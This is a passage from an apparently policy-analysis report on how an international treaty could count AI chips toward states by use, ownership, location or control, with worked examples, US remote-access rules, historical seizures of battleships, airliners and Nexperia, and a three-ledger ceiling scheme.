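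The gap could be even larger for a state whose laboratories rented all their chips abroad, because its total would be zero whether chips were counted by location or by owner. A leading laboratory could realistically operate this way, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips.

The use basis also counts compute against the state that benefits from it. H's total would include only the 40,000 H100-equivalents that its own firms use, and A wouldn't have to use its quota for B's work. B's government is well placed to restrain the laboratory, whose offices, staff and bank accounts are in B. It can order the laboratory to cancel a contract even though the chips are in H.

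H or A could still cut off the laboratory's access to the chips, which is a reason to give less weight to rented chips if the main worry is a war. But losing access after a training run doesn't undo the training.

### From invoice to national total

Cloud companies already record much of what the account needs, because they charge for time. Suppose B's laboratory rents 24,000 H100s for a quarter of a year. The provider's billing record shows the type and number of chips, and when the laboratory received them and gave them back. A quarter of a year has 2,190 hours, so the rental comes to:

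24,000 chips × 2,190 hours = 52,560,000 chip-hours

The contract also lists the customer's legal name, the capacity it has reserved and whether it may resell any. That customer may be a subsidiary in H, so the provider's know-your-customer checks have to establish who owns it and who pays the bills. An inspector can then trace ownership to the ultimate parent, and the hours count toward that parent's home state.

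Finally, the treaty's technical body adds up the hours for each state and converts them back into a stock of chips:

average stock = sum of (chips × H100-equivalents per chip × hours) ÷ 8,760

Dividing 52.56 million by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 6,000, so the rental adds 6,000 H100-equivalents to B's total.

Chips that a company uses itself, as at Sites 1 and 4, generate no invoice. The account could therefore start from a register of owners, credit each chip to its owner's home state for the whole year, and then transfer the hours that foreigners rent to the renters' states. The national totals would still add up to the world's stock, because each transfer subtracts the same hours from one state that it adds to another. But the use basis takes more work than the ownership basis, because inspectors would need the rental records as well as the ownership register.

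The records are easier to check because each contract has two parties. If B's laboratory declares 40 million chip-hours and its foreign providers report 52.56 million, the technical body knows to investigate the contracts between them. To hide the difference, the laboratory would need its providers to falsify their records too.

### Average, peak and reserved capacity

The laboratory had 24,000 chips for three months, which the yearly average of 6,000 doesn't show. Suppose B has negotiated a cap of 320,000 H100-equivalents and already uses 310,000. With the new rental, B's average for the year is 316,000, which is within the cap. But during the quarter of the rental, its firms and laboratory have 334,000, which is 14,000 over the cap.

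Whether that matters depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. The size of a training run depends on the number of chips multiplied by how long they run, so 24,000 H100s can do as much computation in three months as 6,000 can in a year. At half their peak 8-bit speed, either group would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 190 times the 10²⁴ limit above which the MIRI draft bans a training run. An average is therefore a reasonable measure if the cap is meant to limit the total amount of training. But the larger group would finish nine months earlier, and it could run many more copies of a finished model at once, which might matter in a military crisis.

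Negotiators could instead count the peak, meaning the largest number of chips that a renter has at any one time during the year. Or they could count reserved capacity, which is the number of chips that its contracts entitle it to use. The three measures give different totals for the same customer:

| What the laboratory rents | Average over the year | Peak | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 chips on a three-month contract | 6,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 for three months |
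| 6,000 chips on a one-year contract | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 24,000 chips on a one-year contract | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 6,000 chips for a year, with a right to 18,000 more that it never uses | 6,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 24,000 chips for three months, hired by the hour without a reservation | 6,000 | 24,000 | 0 |

A limit on average use lets a renter stay below the limit for most of the period and exceed it for a short time. If the average is taken over calendar years, a renter could even rent 24,000 chips from October to March and average only about 6,000 in each year. Averaging over any twelve consecutive months would prevent the rental from being split between two years, so it would count as about 12,000.

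Under a peak rule, a laboratory has no reason to return the chips early. Once it has rented 24,000 for a day, it can keep them all year and use 210.24 million chip-hours without adding to its total. Adding up annual peaks can also count the same chips more than once. If laboratories from four states each rented the same 24,000 chips for a different quarter of the year, their peaks would add up to 96,000. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the cap at every moment instead, since only one of the four has the chips at any given time.

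Reserved capacity is the easiest of the three to know in advance. Tan notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so a government could predict much of its future total. But this measure misses chips rented by the hour and counts standby capacity that the renter may never use.

The best compromise is probably to apply the cap at every moment to the number of chips a state's renters hold or have reserved, whichever is larger. Chip-hours would then be used to check the invoices. But B's government would have to approve large rentals before its companies signed them, because a single contract could put B in breach.

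The US regulation of November 2026 also measures capacity rather than accumulated hours. Its threshold is access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. On its face, the rule would treat a week's access to 758 H100s the same as a year's.

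### Idle chips, resale and split orders

If H's firms let their contracts at Site 2 lapse and nobody else rents the chips, then under this account the 40,000 H100-equivalents count toward A, the owner's home state, again. A's total rises from 800,000 to 840,000. If A's cap were 800,000, it would be in breach because customers in another country had stopped renting.

Negotiators could leave unrented chips out of the totals. A firm from A could then hold a large reserve, offer it at a price no customer would pay, and start using it in a crisis. A safer exemption would cover only chips that inspectors have sealed and switched off, but the owner couldn't rent those out at short notice. Chips that a customer has rented but left idle still count toward the customer's state, because a chip-hour measures availability, not work done.

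Resale makes it harder to identify the user. Suppose a broker from H rents the 24,000 chips and resells the time to B's laboratory. The original provider's invoice would list the broker as the customer. If the technical body counted only that invoice, it would attribute the compute to H instead of B. If it also counted the broker's invoice to the laboratory, it would count the same 52.56 million chip-hours twice. Every reseller would therefore have to report its customers and deduct the hours it resells. Reporting should stop at the company that chooses what the chips compute, so a business that only sends questions to a finished model wouldn't count as a renter.

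The US regulation covers access through intermediaries as well as direct rental, according to National Law Review. Chip sellers have to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. A treaty could encourage the same diligence by counting rented hours toward the chip owner's country until someone proves who used them. A's firm would then have a reason to refuse brokers who won't name their customers, at least when A is near its cap.

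Splitting an order across data centres helps a renter only if small rentals don't count. Without a minimum, 24,000 chips add the same amount to B's total whether they are in one data centre or forty. But reporting every small rental would be expensive, so negotiators would probably set a threshold. If they copied the American threshold and applied it to each data centre separately, the laboratory could rent all 24,000 H100s without any of them counting, by spreading them across 32 sites with no more than 757 at each.

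According to WilmerHale, the US regulation limits this by adding up access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It also adds up all the covered customers at a site, so several Chinese companies can't each claim a separate allowance there. Thirty-two sites working on one training run would presumably be linked, but they might not be if each ran its own small experiments. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest. A treaty could cover unlinked sites by applying its threshold to a renter's worldwide total, but only a body with access to every provider's records could calculate that total.

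### The US dispute over remote access

The United States has tried to find out who rents advanced chips and to stop some of them from doing so. This is the closest practical test of counting rented compute toward the country that uses it. The dispute over this effort is about whether companies from rival countries should have access at all, so only some of the arguments apply to a treaty that permits rental and counts it.

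In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and collect details such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version. The rule would have produced many of the records needed to count rented compute for the country that uses it, but it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips unless that company resold an American provider's service.

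The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled items, in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Bureau could require a licence to rent out a chip, even if the chip never moves, and penalise a company that rented it out without one. The bill itself wouldn't prohibit any rentals, because the Bureau would still have to write the rules.

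The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden, back a Senate version, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the congressional term ends in early January 2027.

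Part of the Remote Access Security Act's purpose may survive in another bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that both parties were pushing to add chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were circulating text from several proposals, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips. The roundup doesn't list the Remote Access Security Act among these proposals.

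The November regulation does some of what the Act was meant to do, but its legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had campaigned for the Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Instead, under the regulation, a change in how a foreign data centre uses its chips counts as a transfer that needs a licence. The Bureau also maintains that an older rule has covered some of these rentals since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

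The regulation also doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported. The Act would cover them, and Tan thinks it makes sense to close both routes at once, since Chinese companies could otherwise rent chips in American data centres. A treaty would also need to cover both, or B's laboratory could rent chips at Site 1 in A without adding to B's total.

Supporters of the Act argue that it is inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, calls cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the November regulation for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The inconsistency argument applies equally to a treaty cap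 that counts the chips a country buys but ignores those it rents. Supporters also expect that closing the rental route would give Washington more leverage when it negotiates over chip licences, but this has no bearing on how to count chips.

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. It also has a financial stake, and said in July that the Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. CNBC reported that Nvidia had warned customers of possible legal action if the bill passed, and that for now it would not sell to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

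A limit of one half is a poor substitute for counting the compute a country rents, because it restricts the share rather than the amount. A cloud company with a million chips could rent 500,000 to Chinese firms and comply, while one with 1,000 chips would exceed the limit by renting them 501. The Bureau's reading of its 2023 rule has a similar weakness, because one of its tests is whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If the same test applied to B's laboratory, which uses 60% of Site 2, the owner could add 20,000 H100-equivalents for other customers. The laboratory's share would then fall to exactly half, and it would pass while using as much compute as before.

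Cloud companies object to the cost and disruption. Crowell & Moring note that for nearly twenty years these companies have built their compliance systems on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. Under the Act they would have to vet their users, and Tan reports a concern that the expense could push foreign data centres toward Chinese chips. A treaty would impose the same expense, but a shift to Chinese chips would matter less because those chips would count too, provided inspectors could see the records of the data centres using them.

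Opponents also argue that individual renters are often too small to matter. Tan's example is a Shanghai start-up with access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. That may justify allowing the contract, but it doesn't justify leaving it out of a national total, because many such contracts can add up to a lot of compute.

Host states could lose revenue and may resent American authority over buildings on their soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds to their reasons for resentment by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Under a treaty, H would have consented to the checks, but it would still earn money from B's laboratory while the hours counted toward B's total. H would therefore have little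 reason to look closely at a customer who claimed to come from somewhere else.

Under the new regulation, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Their applications may show how much they know about their customers. The Bureau may struggle to check the applications, since the US Government Accountability Office has found that it is already stretched by its work on hardware exports, according to Tan.

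### What providers can see without reading the work

A count by use only needs to record who had which chips and for how long. It would not require cloud companies to inspect customers' code and data, a step customers may fear. The companies need to know the number of chips and the hours to bill correctly. They can also measure the power the machines draw and the volume of traffic between them without opening any files. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, though they have the technical means to do so, according to Tan. A count by use would let them keep to that policy.

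Exempting some kinds of work makes privacy harder to protect, because somebody has to find out what a customer is running to verify that it qualifies. The US regulation, for example, exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. A treaty could avoid this problem by counting all time on AI chips, whatever the purpose. Some harmless work would then count toward national totals, but negotiators could allow for that by setting higher caps.

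Billing records are sensitive even without the code. A competitor who saw a laboratory's contract for 24,000 chips over three months could guess that it was training a large model and roughly when it would finish. The technical body could keep customer names confidential and publish only national totals, with a delay. But in a country with one large laboratory, the total would still reveal much of that laboratory's activity.

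B's government may worry more that a company from A holds the records. US law already allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and some opponents of cloud controls see this as a reason to keep Chinese customers. Tan suspects that Chinese firms prefer data centres in other countries partly because of this surveillance. A use account would make B depend on such companies' records in a new way, because their invoices could put B in breach of the treaty. B could contest a wrong figure only if its laboratory kept its own matching records and filed them with the technical body.

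## Counting by control: who could seize or shut off the chips

The control basis counts chips toward the state that would end up able to decide what runs on them if states fought for control of them. An invoice from last quarter doesn't establish who would have the chips in a war. If H and A became hostile, H's police could enter Site 2 and take control of 100,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of the contracts. A's firm could try to disable the chips before the police arrived.

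Governments limit weapons mainly because they fear what a rival could do once relations have broken down, when it would have little reason to honour leases or shareholders' rights. If states cap compute for the same reason, each state's total should be the compute it could command in a crisis, as under this rule. The majority rule credits A with 900,000 H100-equivalents, but A's government can rely on the 100,000 in H only if it trusts H not to seize them or shut them off.

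Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a state's legal claim to the chips gives it control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### Why control usually goes with location

H's police or soldiers could enter Site 2 within hours. H can also order the grid operator to keep the power on and the telecoms companies to cut the data cables. A would have to act through those cables, through staff whom H can arrest, or by sending its own forces into H.

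The control basis therefore usually gives the same totals as the location basis. If H seized Site 2 in working order, 100,000 H100-equivalents would move from A's total to H's. B's total would stay at 200,000, although its laboratory would lose the 60,000 it rents at the site.

There are exceptions. If the data centre stood inside one of A's military bases in H, A's troops would get to it before H's. H might also depend on A for its defence and not dare to seize the chips or shut them off.

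### Getting a seized data centre to work

After taking the building, H would have to get useful work out of the chips. Power should be the easiest part, because the site already draws on H's grid. If the chips were all H100s, they and their cooling would need roughly 140 megawatts. But a departing engineer could sabotage the site. According to Brookings, disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

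The owner's software is a bigger obstacle. A cloud company manages its servers through accounts and programs that it controls from its own offices, so H's engineers would probably have to wipe the machines and reinstall everything. This would be tedious but feasible with Nvidia chips, because the drivers and most other software are easy to obtain and many engineers know them. It would be harder with Google's TPUs, because far fewer people outside Google have run them at scale.

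Encryption protects the data more than the chips. If the keys are in A, H can't read the models and customer files on the disks, but it can erase the disks and use the machines. It would then have to download a publicly available model or train its own, which takes skilled people as well as chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, note that many countries hoping to build AI industries are short of skilled people. H could more easily start by running a finished model, because a single server with eight chips can often do that, whereas a large training run needs the whole network to work.

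The site would then slowly wear out. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 220 of them. Over a full year, that comes to:

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09 faults per chip

If every fault ruined a chip and H had no spares, Site 2 would have about 91,000 working chips after one year and 75,000 after three. This probably overstates chip losses, since restarts and repairs clear some faults, but switches, power supplies and pumps also fail. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that an AI chip lasts three to five years in any case.

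No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so nobody knows how long it would take to restart one after a seizure. Weeks or months seems a reasonable guess. The delay matters as much as the wear on the hardware, because a site that takes two months to restart is useless in a six-week crisis.

### What the owner can shut off

As long as the cables work, A's firm can lock H's staff out, delete the encryption keys and shut down the servers. It doesn't need a special feature in the chips, but it does need a little warning, because no command from A can get through once H has disconnected the site.

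Nvidia says it couldn't switch off the chips either. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips, according to TechInformed. TechRound reports that when Nvidia later presented an optional monitoring service for data centres, it said there was "no kill switch" and that its servers couldn't send new data back to the processors. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes a similar assurance that the chips have no tracking hardware or backdoors. Outsiders can't easily prove that a complex chip has no hidden function, so a treaty could hardly rely on Nvidia's word alone.

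Tracking is becoming more common. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that the tool is a program on the customer's servers that sends readings to Nvidia but can't change anything. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. If H seized the chips, it could remove the program. A would notice that the readings had stopped, but the chips would keep working.

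The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in early December 2026 (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

The bill's June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), accepts checks such as on-site audits, sworn statements from American companies, and "pings" that estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach it. It also states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, says a chip would keep working even if someone moved it.

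The clause doesn't forbid a chip maker from adding a switch, though, and the department would have to study stronger mechanisms each year for several years. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version of the bill ordered a study that could lead to such a switch. The critics mainly worry that hackers could exploit the switch, which would also be a serious flaw in an arms agreement.

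A switch that depends on an incoming command won't work if the host cuts the cables. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024, RAND) describes an alternative in which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. If A withheld the next licence, Site 2 would shut down by itself. H would have to break the chips' protection to keep them running, and it would know from the start that A could shut the site at any time. As far as anyone outside the manufacturers knows, commercial AI chips don't currently work this way.

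For now, A's government has more power over the next generation of chips than over those already installed. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of refusing future export licences the government's strongest tool, because H will need replacements within a few years. The threat may deter H from seizing Site 2, but it wouldn't recover the chips if H seized them anyway.

State A could also destroy the site with missiles or sabotage, as Plan A envisages for the data centres in Mongolia and Canada. But the ability to destroy a chip can't be enough to count as control, because every state with long-range drones would then control every data centre within reach.

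### Battleships, airliners and a chipmaker

At the start of August 1914, days before entering the First World War, Britain seized two battleships that its shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had paid for them, partly through public donations, and a crew had already arrived in England to collect the larger one. Britain renamed the ships *Agincourt* and *Erin*. Both joined its main fleet within about six weeks and served until the end of the war.

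Ownership would have been a poor guide to who would use these ships. The case caused enough difficulty that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 included a rule on warships built for other countries. But Britain was an unusually capable host, because it had the builders, the plans, the ammunition and the world's largest navy to supply crews. H has none of these advantages if its chips, spare parts and software all come from abroad.

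In the same month, two German warships, the *Goeben* and the *Breslau*, passed to the Ottoman navy. They flew the Ottoman flag in Ottoman waters but kept their German crews and a German admiral. In October the admiral led an attack on Russian ports that only some Ottoman ministers backed, and the empire was soon at war. Counting by location or ownership would have assigned the ships to the Ottomans, although Germans were running them. A data centre whose only competent staff come from A might be similar, at least until H found replacements.

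Russia's seizure of foreign airliners is closer to Site 2, because Russia held the aircraft but depended on foreign manufacturers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Russia banned the export of the planes and let the airlines re-register them at home. More than 400 aircraft, worth almost $10 billion, stayed in the country.

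Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical support. The airlines took parts from grounded planes and bought others through intermediaries, and many of the aircraft were still flying three years later. The aircraft were less useful, though, because their owners might seize them on many foreign routes. Chips avoid this risk because they can be used without leaving the building.

The owners received insurance money instead of their planes. In 2023 AerCap, the largest aircraft leasing company, received about $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and some spare engines that Aeroflot had leased. In June 2025 the High Court in London found that insurers owed AerCap and other lessors several billion dollars more, and dated the loss to Russia's export ban of 10 March 2022. A register of owners that changed only on settlement would have listed the 17 aircraft as foreign for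 a year and a half after Russia took control of them. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, investment treaties can protect assets such as leases, permits and grid access, so a foreign owner of a data centre might also have a claim against the host country, though any damages would arrive long after the crisis.

The third case concerns a company rather than a stock of machines. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry invoked a law that let it block or reverse management decisions at Nexperia. In separate proceedings, an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive and put an independent administrator in charge of nearly all the voting shares. According to The Insider's *Китай арестовал активы голландского Nexperia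 по антисанкционному иску* (2026), Wingtech remained the owner but lost control of the company.

The Dutch authorities did not gain control of all of Nexperia, however. In October 2025 its Chinese subsidiaries stopped following orders from Nijmegen (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026). A plant in Dongguan had supplied about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, the head of the Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). China also restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which left carmakers short of parts. The Dutch ministry suspended its order in November, but the court kept its own measures in place (IO+, *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings*, 2026).

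More than a year later, each side still controls roughly what is in its own territory. The Chinese business lost its supply of wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Its top executive says it reached mass production on a new type of wafer in less than 11 months, according to the Chinese state media article *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026). Nexperia is demanding $2 billion from Wingtech and others over this separate supply chain. Wingtech says the court-appointed managers have proposed leaving it the Chinese operations and giving outside investors a majority of the rest. It calls this expropriation (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). The managers deny that they plan to divide the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

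Wingtech's auditor couldn't verify 57% of the company's assets, most of them in Nexperia entities that Wingtech can't access. An owner in that position couldn't give a treaty inspector a reliable count of its chips either.

British, Russian, Dutch and Chinese authorities all kept control of assets in their territory, and the seized assets stayed useful for years, even when the supplier was hostile. This is good evidence that H could keep Site 2 if it wanted to. It is weaker evidence that H could run the site well, because there are decades of shared know-how about operating battleships and airliners but not large AI clusters.

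### Data centres in the Gulf

Control may matter most in the Gulf states. According to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Abu Dhabi's planned campus would draw five gigawatts, and the accompanying deal includes planned imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Deliveries did not start straight after the deals of May 2025, because exporters still needed US approval (Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). An expert quoted by Broadband Breakfast said that Washington had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to G42. Most of the compute that a Gulf government could seize is therefore still only planned.

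In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered the risk of seizure. They thought that nationalising several companies' data centres and combining them "would not be straightforward", and recommended dividing the chips between companies. They also preferred the main recipients to be American firms' subsidiaries or joint ventures, though they conceded that it would remain unclear which country had ultimate authority over the AI systems there. Dividing the chips helps most against a government that plans to train one enormous model, and less against one that wants to run many copies of an existing model, because the copies can run at separate sites.

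Brookings worries more about leverage than outright seizure. Once American companies depend on data centres that would be expensive to move, a host can press for concessions in a dispute without seizing the sites. Local law may also let it compel a company to disclose data or change how a site operates. Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies" would address part of this problem by letting foreign governments and firms keep their systems under their own national laws, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. Such a promise may settle who can demand data, but a host that decided to take the chips could break it.

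The attacks so far have come from outside the host countries. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and power interruptions, and that fire suppression systems also caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, has paused its investments in the region after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites (Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*).

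Brookings notes that reinforced buildings and air defences are costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, and that no agreement with the host can guarantee a site's safety. A count by control could therefore include chips that neither the owner nor the host would have in a crisis. The host would still hold any that survived.

### Possible or likely control

A treaty has to assign Site 2 before anyone knows how a crisis would end. There are at least three plausible outcomes:

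| What happens at Site 2 | A | H | B | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H leaves it alone | 900,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,150,000 |
| H takes it in working order | 800,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 1,150,000 |
| H takes it, but A disables the chips | 800,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,050,000 |

If H seizes the site, A loses the 100,000 chips whether or not its firm disables them. Disabling them would only stop H from using them.

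Negotiators could try to count likely control by giving each outcome a probability. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, A's total would be 860,000 and H's would be 80,000. But nobody could verify those percentages, and an election in H might change them overnight even if no chips moved. A would also have a reason to exaggerate the risk of a seizure, because that would lower its total, while H would insist that it would never seize the chips.

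Worse, a reliable switch would leave the chips out of every country's total. If everyone agreed that A would disable Site 2 before H could use it, neither state could use the chips in a confrontation. Yet A's firm could keep renting them out every day and build more sites on the same terms without adding to any total.

It is safer to count possible control and to judge it by facts inspectors can check, such as whose territory a site is on and whose forces guard it. Under this rule, Site 2 would count toward H's total. This may be unfair to a host that does not intend to seize anything, but H's intentions could change much faster than the data centre could be moved. Negotiators could still consider how likely a seizure is when they set the caps, since the caps are a political bargain.

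Under this rule, a seizure would not change any country's total, because H's total would already include the chips. The cap would therefore not discourage seizures, and the treaty would need a separate ban on taking foreign-owned chips. B would also still have its complaint about the fifth site, because A's firm could use the chips there for years without adding to A's total.

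## Combining the methods, and the US chip caps that did so

An agreement could keep the count by territory and still answer B's complaint by holding each state to more than one total. Each chip would appear on one ledger under the state where it is located and on another under the state whose company owns it. A third ledger could record the chips each state's companies use, including those they rent. Each state would have a separate ceiling on each ledger and would have to stay under all of them.

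### Three ceilings for each state

The territory ledger limits what a government could seize, so it also achieves most of what the control basis is meant to achieve. The ownership ledger limits how much a country's companies can build abroad, and the use ledger limits how much its laboratories can train. Negotiators who disagree about which of these limits matters most could still sign the same treaty. The adapted CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe already paired national with territorial ceilings.

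Suppose A, H and B agree on these ceilings, in H100-equivalents:

| Ledger | A | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 800,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Ownership | 900,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Use | 800,000 | 100,000 | 320,000 |

All three states comply at first, though A has no room left on any ledger. Four moves then test the ceilings, each starting from the original four sites:

| Move | Territory | Ownership | Use |
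|---|---|---|---|
| A's firm builds a fifth site of 100,000 in H for itself | H reaches its ceiling | A is 100,000 over | A is 100,000 over |
| The owner of Site 2 ships its chips to B and keeps its customers | B is 50,000 over | No change | No change |
| B's laboratory takes over the contracts of H's firms at Site 2 | No change | No change | B is 30,000 over |
| A's firm sells Site 2 to a shell company in H and leases it back | No change | H is 50,000 over | No change |

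The fifth site now puts A in breach, even though it fits under H's ceiling. Each of the other moves breaks a different ceiling and only that one, so an agreement that dropped any ledger would allow one of those moves.

Some evasion would still work. If the shell company bought only half of Site 2, H's ownership total would be exactly 100,000 and nobody would be in breach. A's firm could then add 50,000 new chips in H without exceeding A's ownership ceiling, although those chips would show up in the use ledger if the firm used them itself. A front company in H that rented chips for B's laboratory could evade all three ledgers.

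Separate ledgers also help inspectors find missing chips. If every state is a party, each ledger should add up to the same 1,150,000. If H declares 150,000 chips on its territory but the owners' declarations cover only 100,000 of them, inspectors would know to look for the owner of the other 50,000.

Adding the ledgers together would give a misleading total of 3,450,000, three times the number of chips that exist. A single ceiling on the sum would also be easy to exploit, because a chip that B owns and uses at home counts three times in B's sum, whereas one that its laboratory rents abroad counts once. B's sum is 710,000 (200,000 + 200,000 + 310,000). If B scrapped 50,000 chips at home, its sum would fall by 150,000, and its laboratory could rent 150,000 more abroad. The sum would return to 710,000, but B could use 410,000 H100-equivalents instead of 310,000.

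The main drawback is the work involved, since three states need nine ceilings and inspectors need site visits, company registers and rental records. The ceilings also need some slack, because any chips that H's firms stopped renting at Site 2 would count toward A's total again on the use ledger and put A over its ceiling. The territory and use ledgers alone would catch every move in the table except the sale to the shell company, which mainly changes paperwork, not anyone's computing power. But the use ledger is the hardest to check, so negotiators might sensibly start with territory and ownership and add only the largest rentals.

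### The country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US government issued a rule that combined these tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and set out who could have how many. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described it as one of the administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policymaking.

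Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the main provisions never applied. That month the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, about a January 2026 rule, notes that the Bureau still hadn't formally rescinded the diffusion rule. A copy of the code on CustomsMobile still contained the limits for US companies in August 2026.

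The rule was an export control, so the US government set every limit and put none on chips in the US. It is a useful example of how to count chips, but it is weak evidence of what states would agree to.

It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, had no national limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial, as did Macau. Every other country received an allocation for 2025 to 2027, in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. Each country could receive 790,000,000 TPP. Since an H100 scores 15,832, the allocation in H100s was:

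790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The cap was a single total for the whole period, and it was the same for India as for Iceland. If a government assured the US government that it would protect the chips, the Bureau could raise the cap by up to 100%, to about 99,800 H100s.

The allocation was a running total of licences, although it looks like a cap on the chips in a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security would add up the TPP it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025 and ignore earlier exports. Two countries with the same unused allocation could therefore have very different numbers of chips. Chips that broke, left the country or changed hands would drop out of the total.

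Each licence application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, which made it harder to reserve quota for speculative sales. The Bureau also set up a public dashboard of the licensed totals, so a government could see how much of its quota was left. A treaty could copy both measures, but it would have to start with an inventory of the chips already in place and count chips from every maker, because a licence total would not include any that a country bought from Huawei.

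### Chips outside the country total

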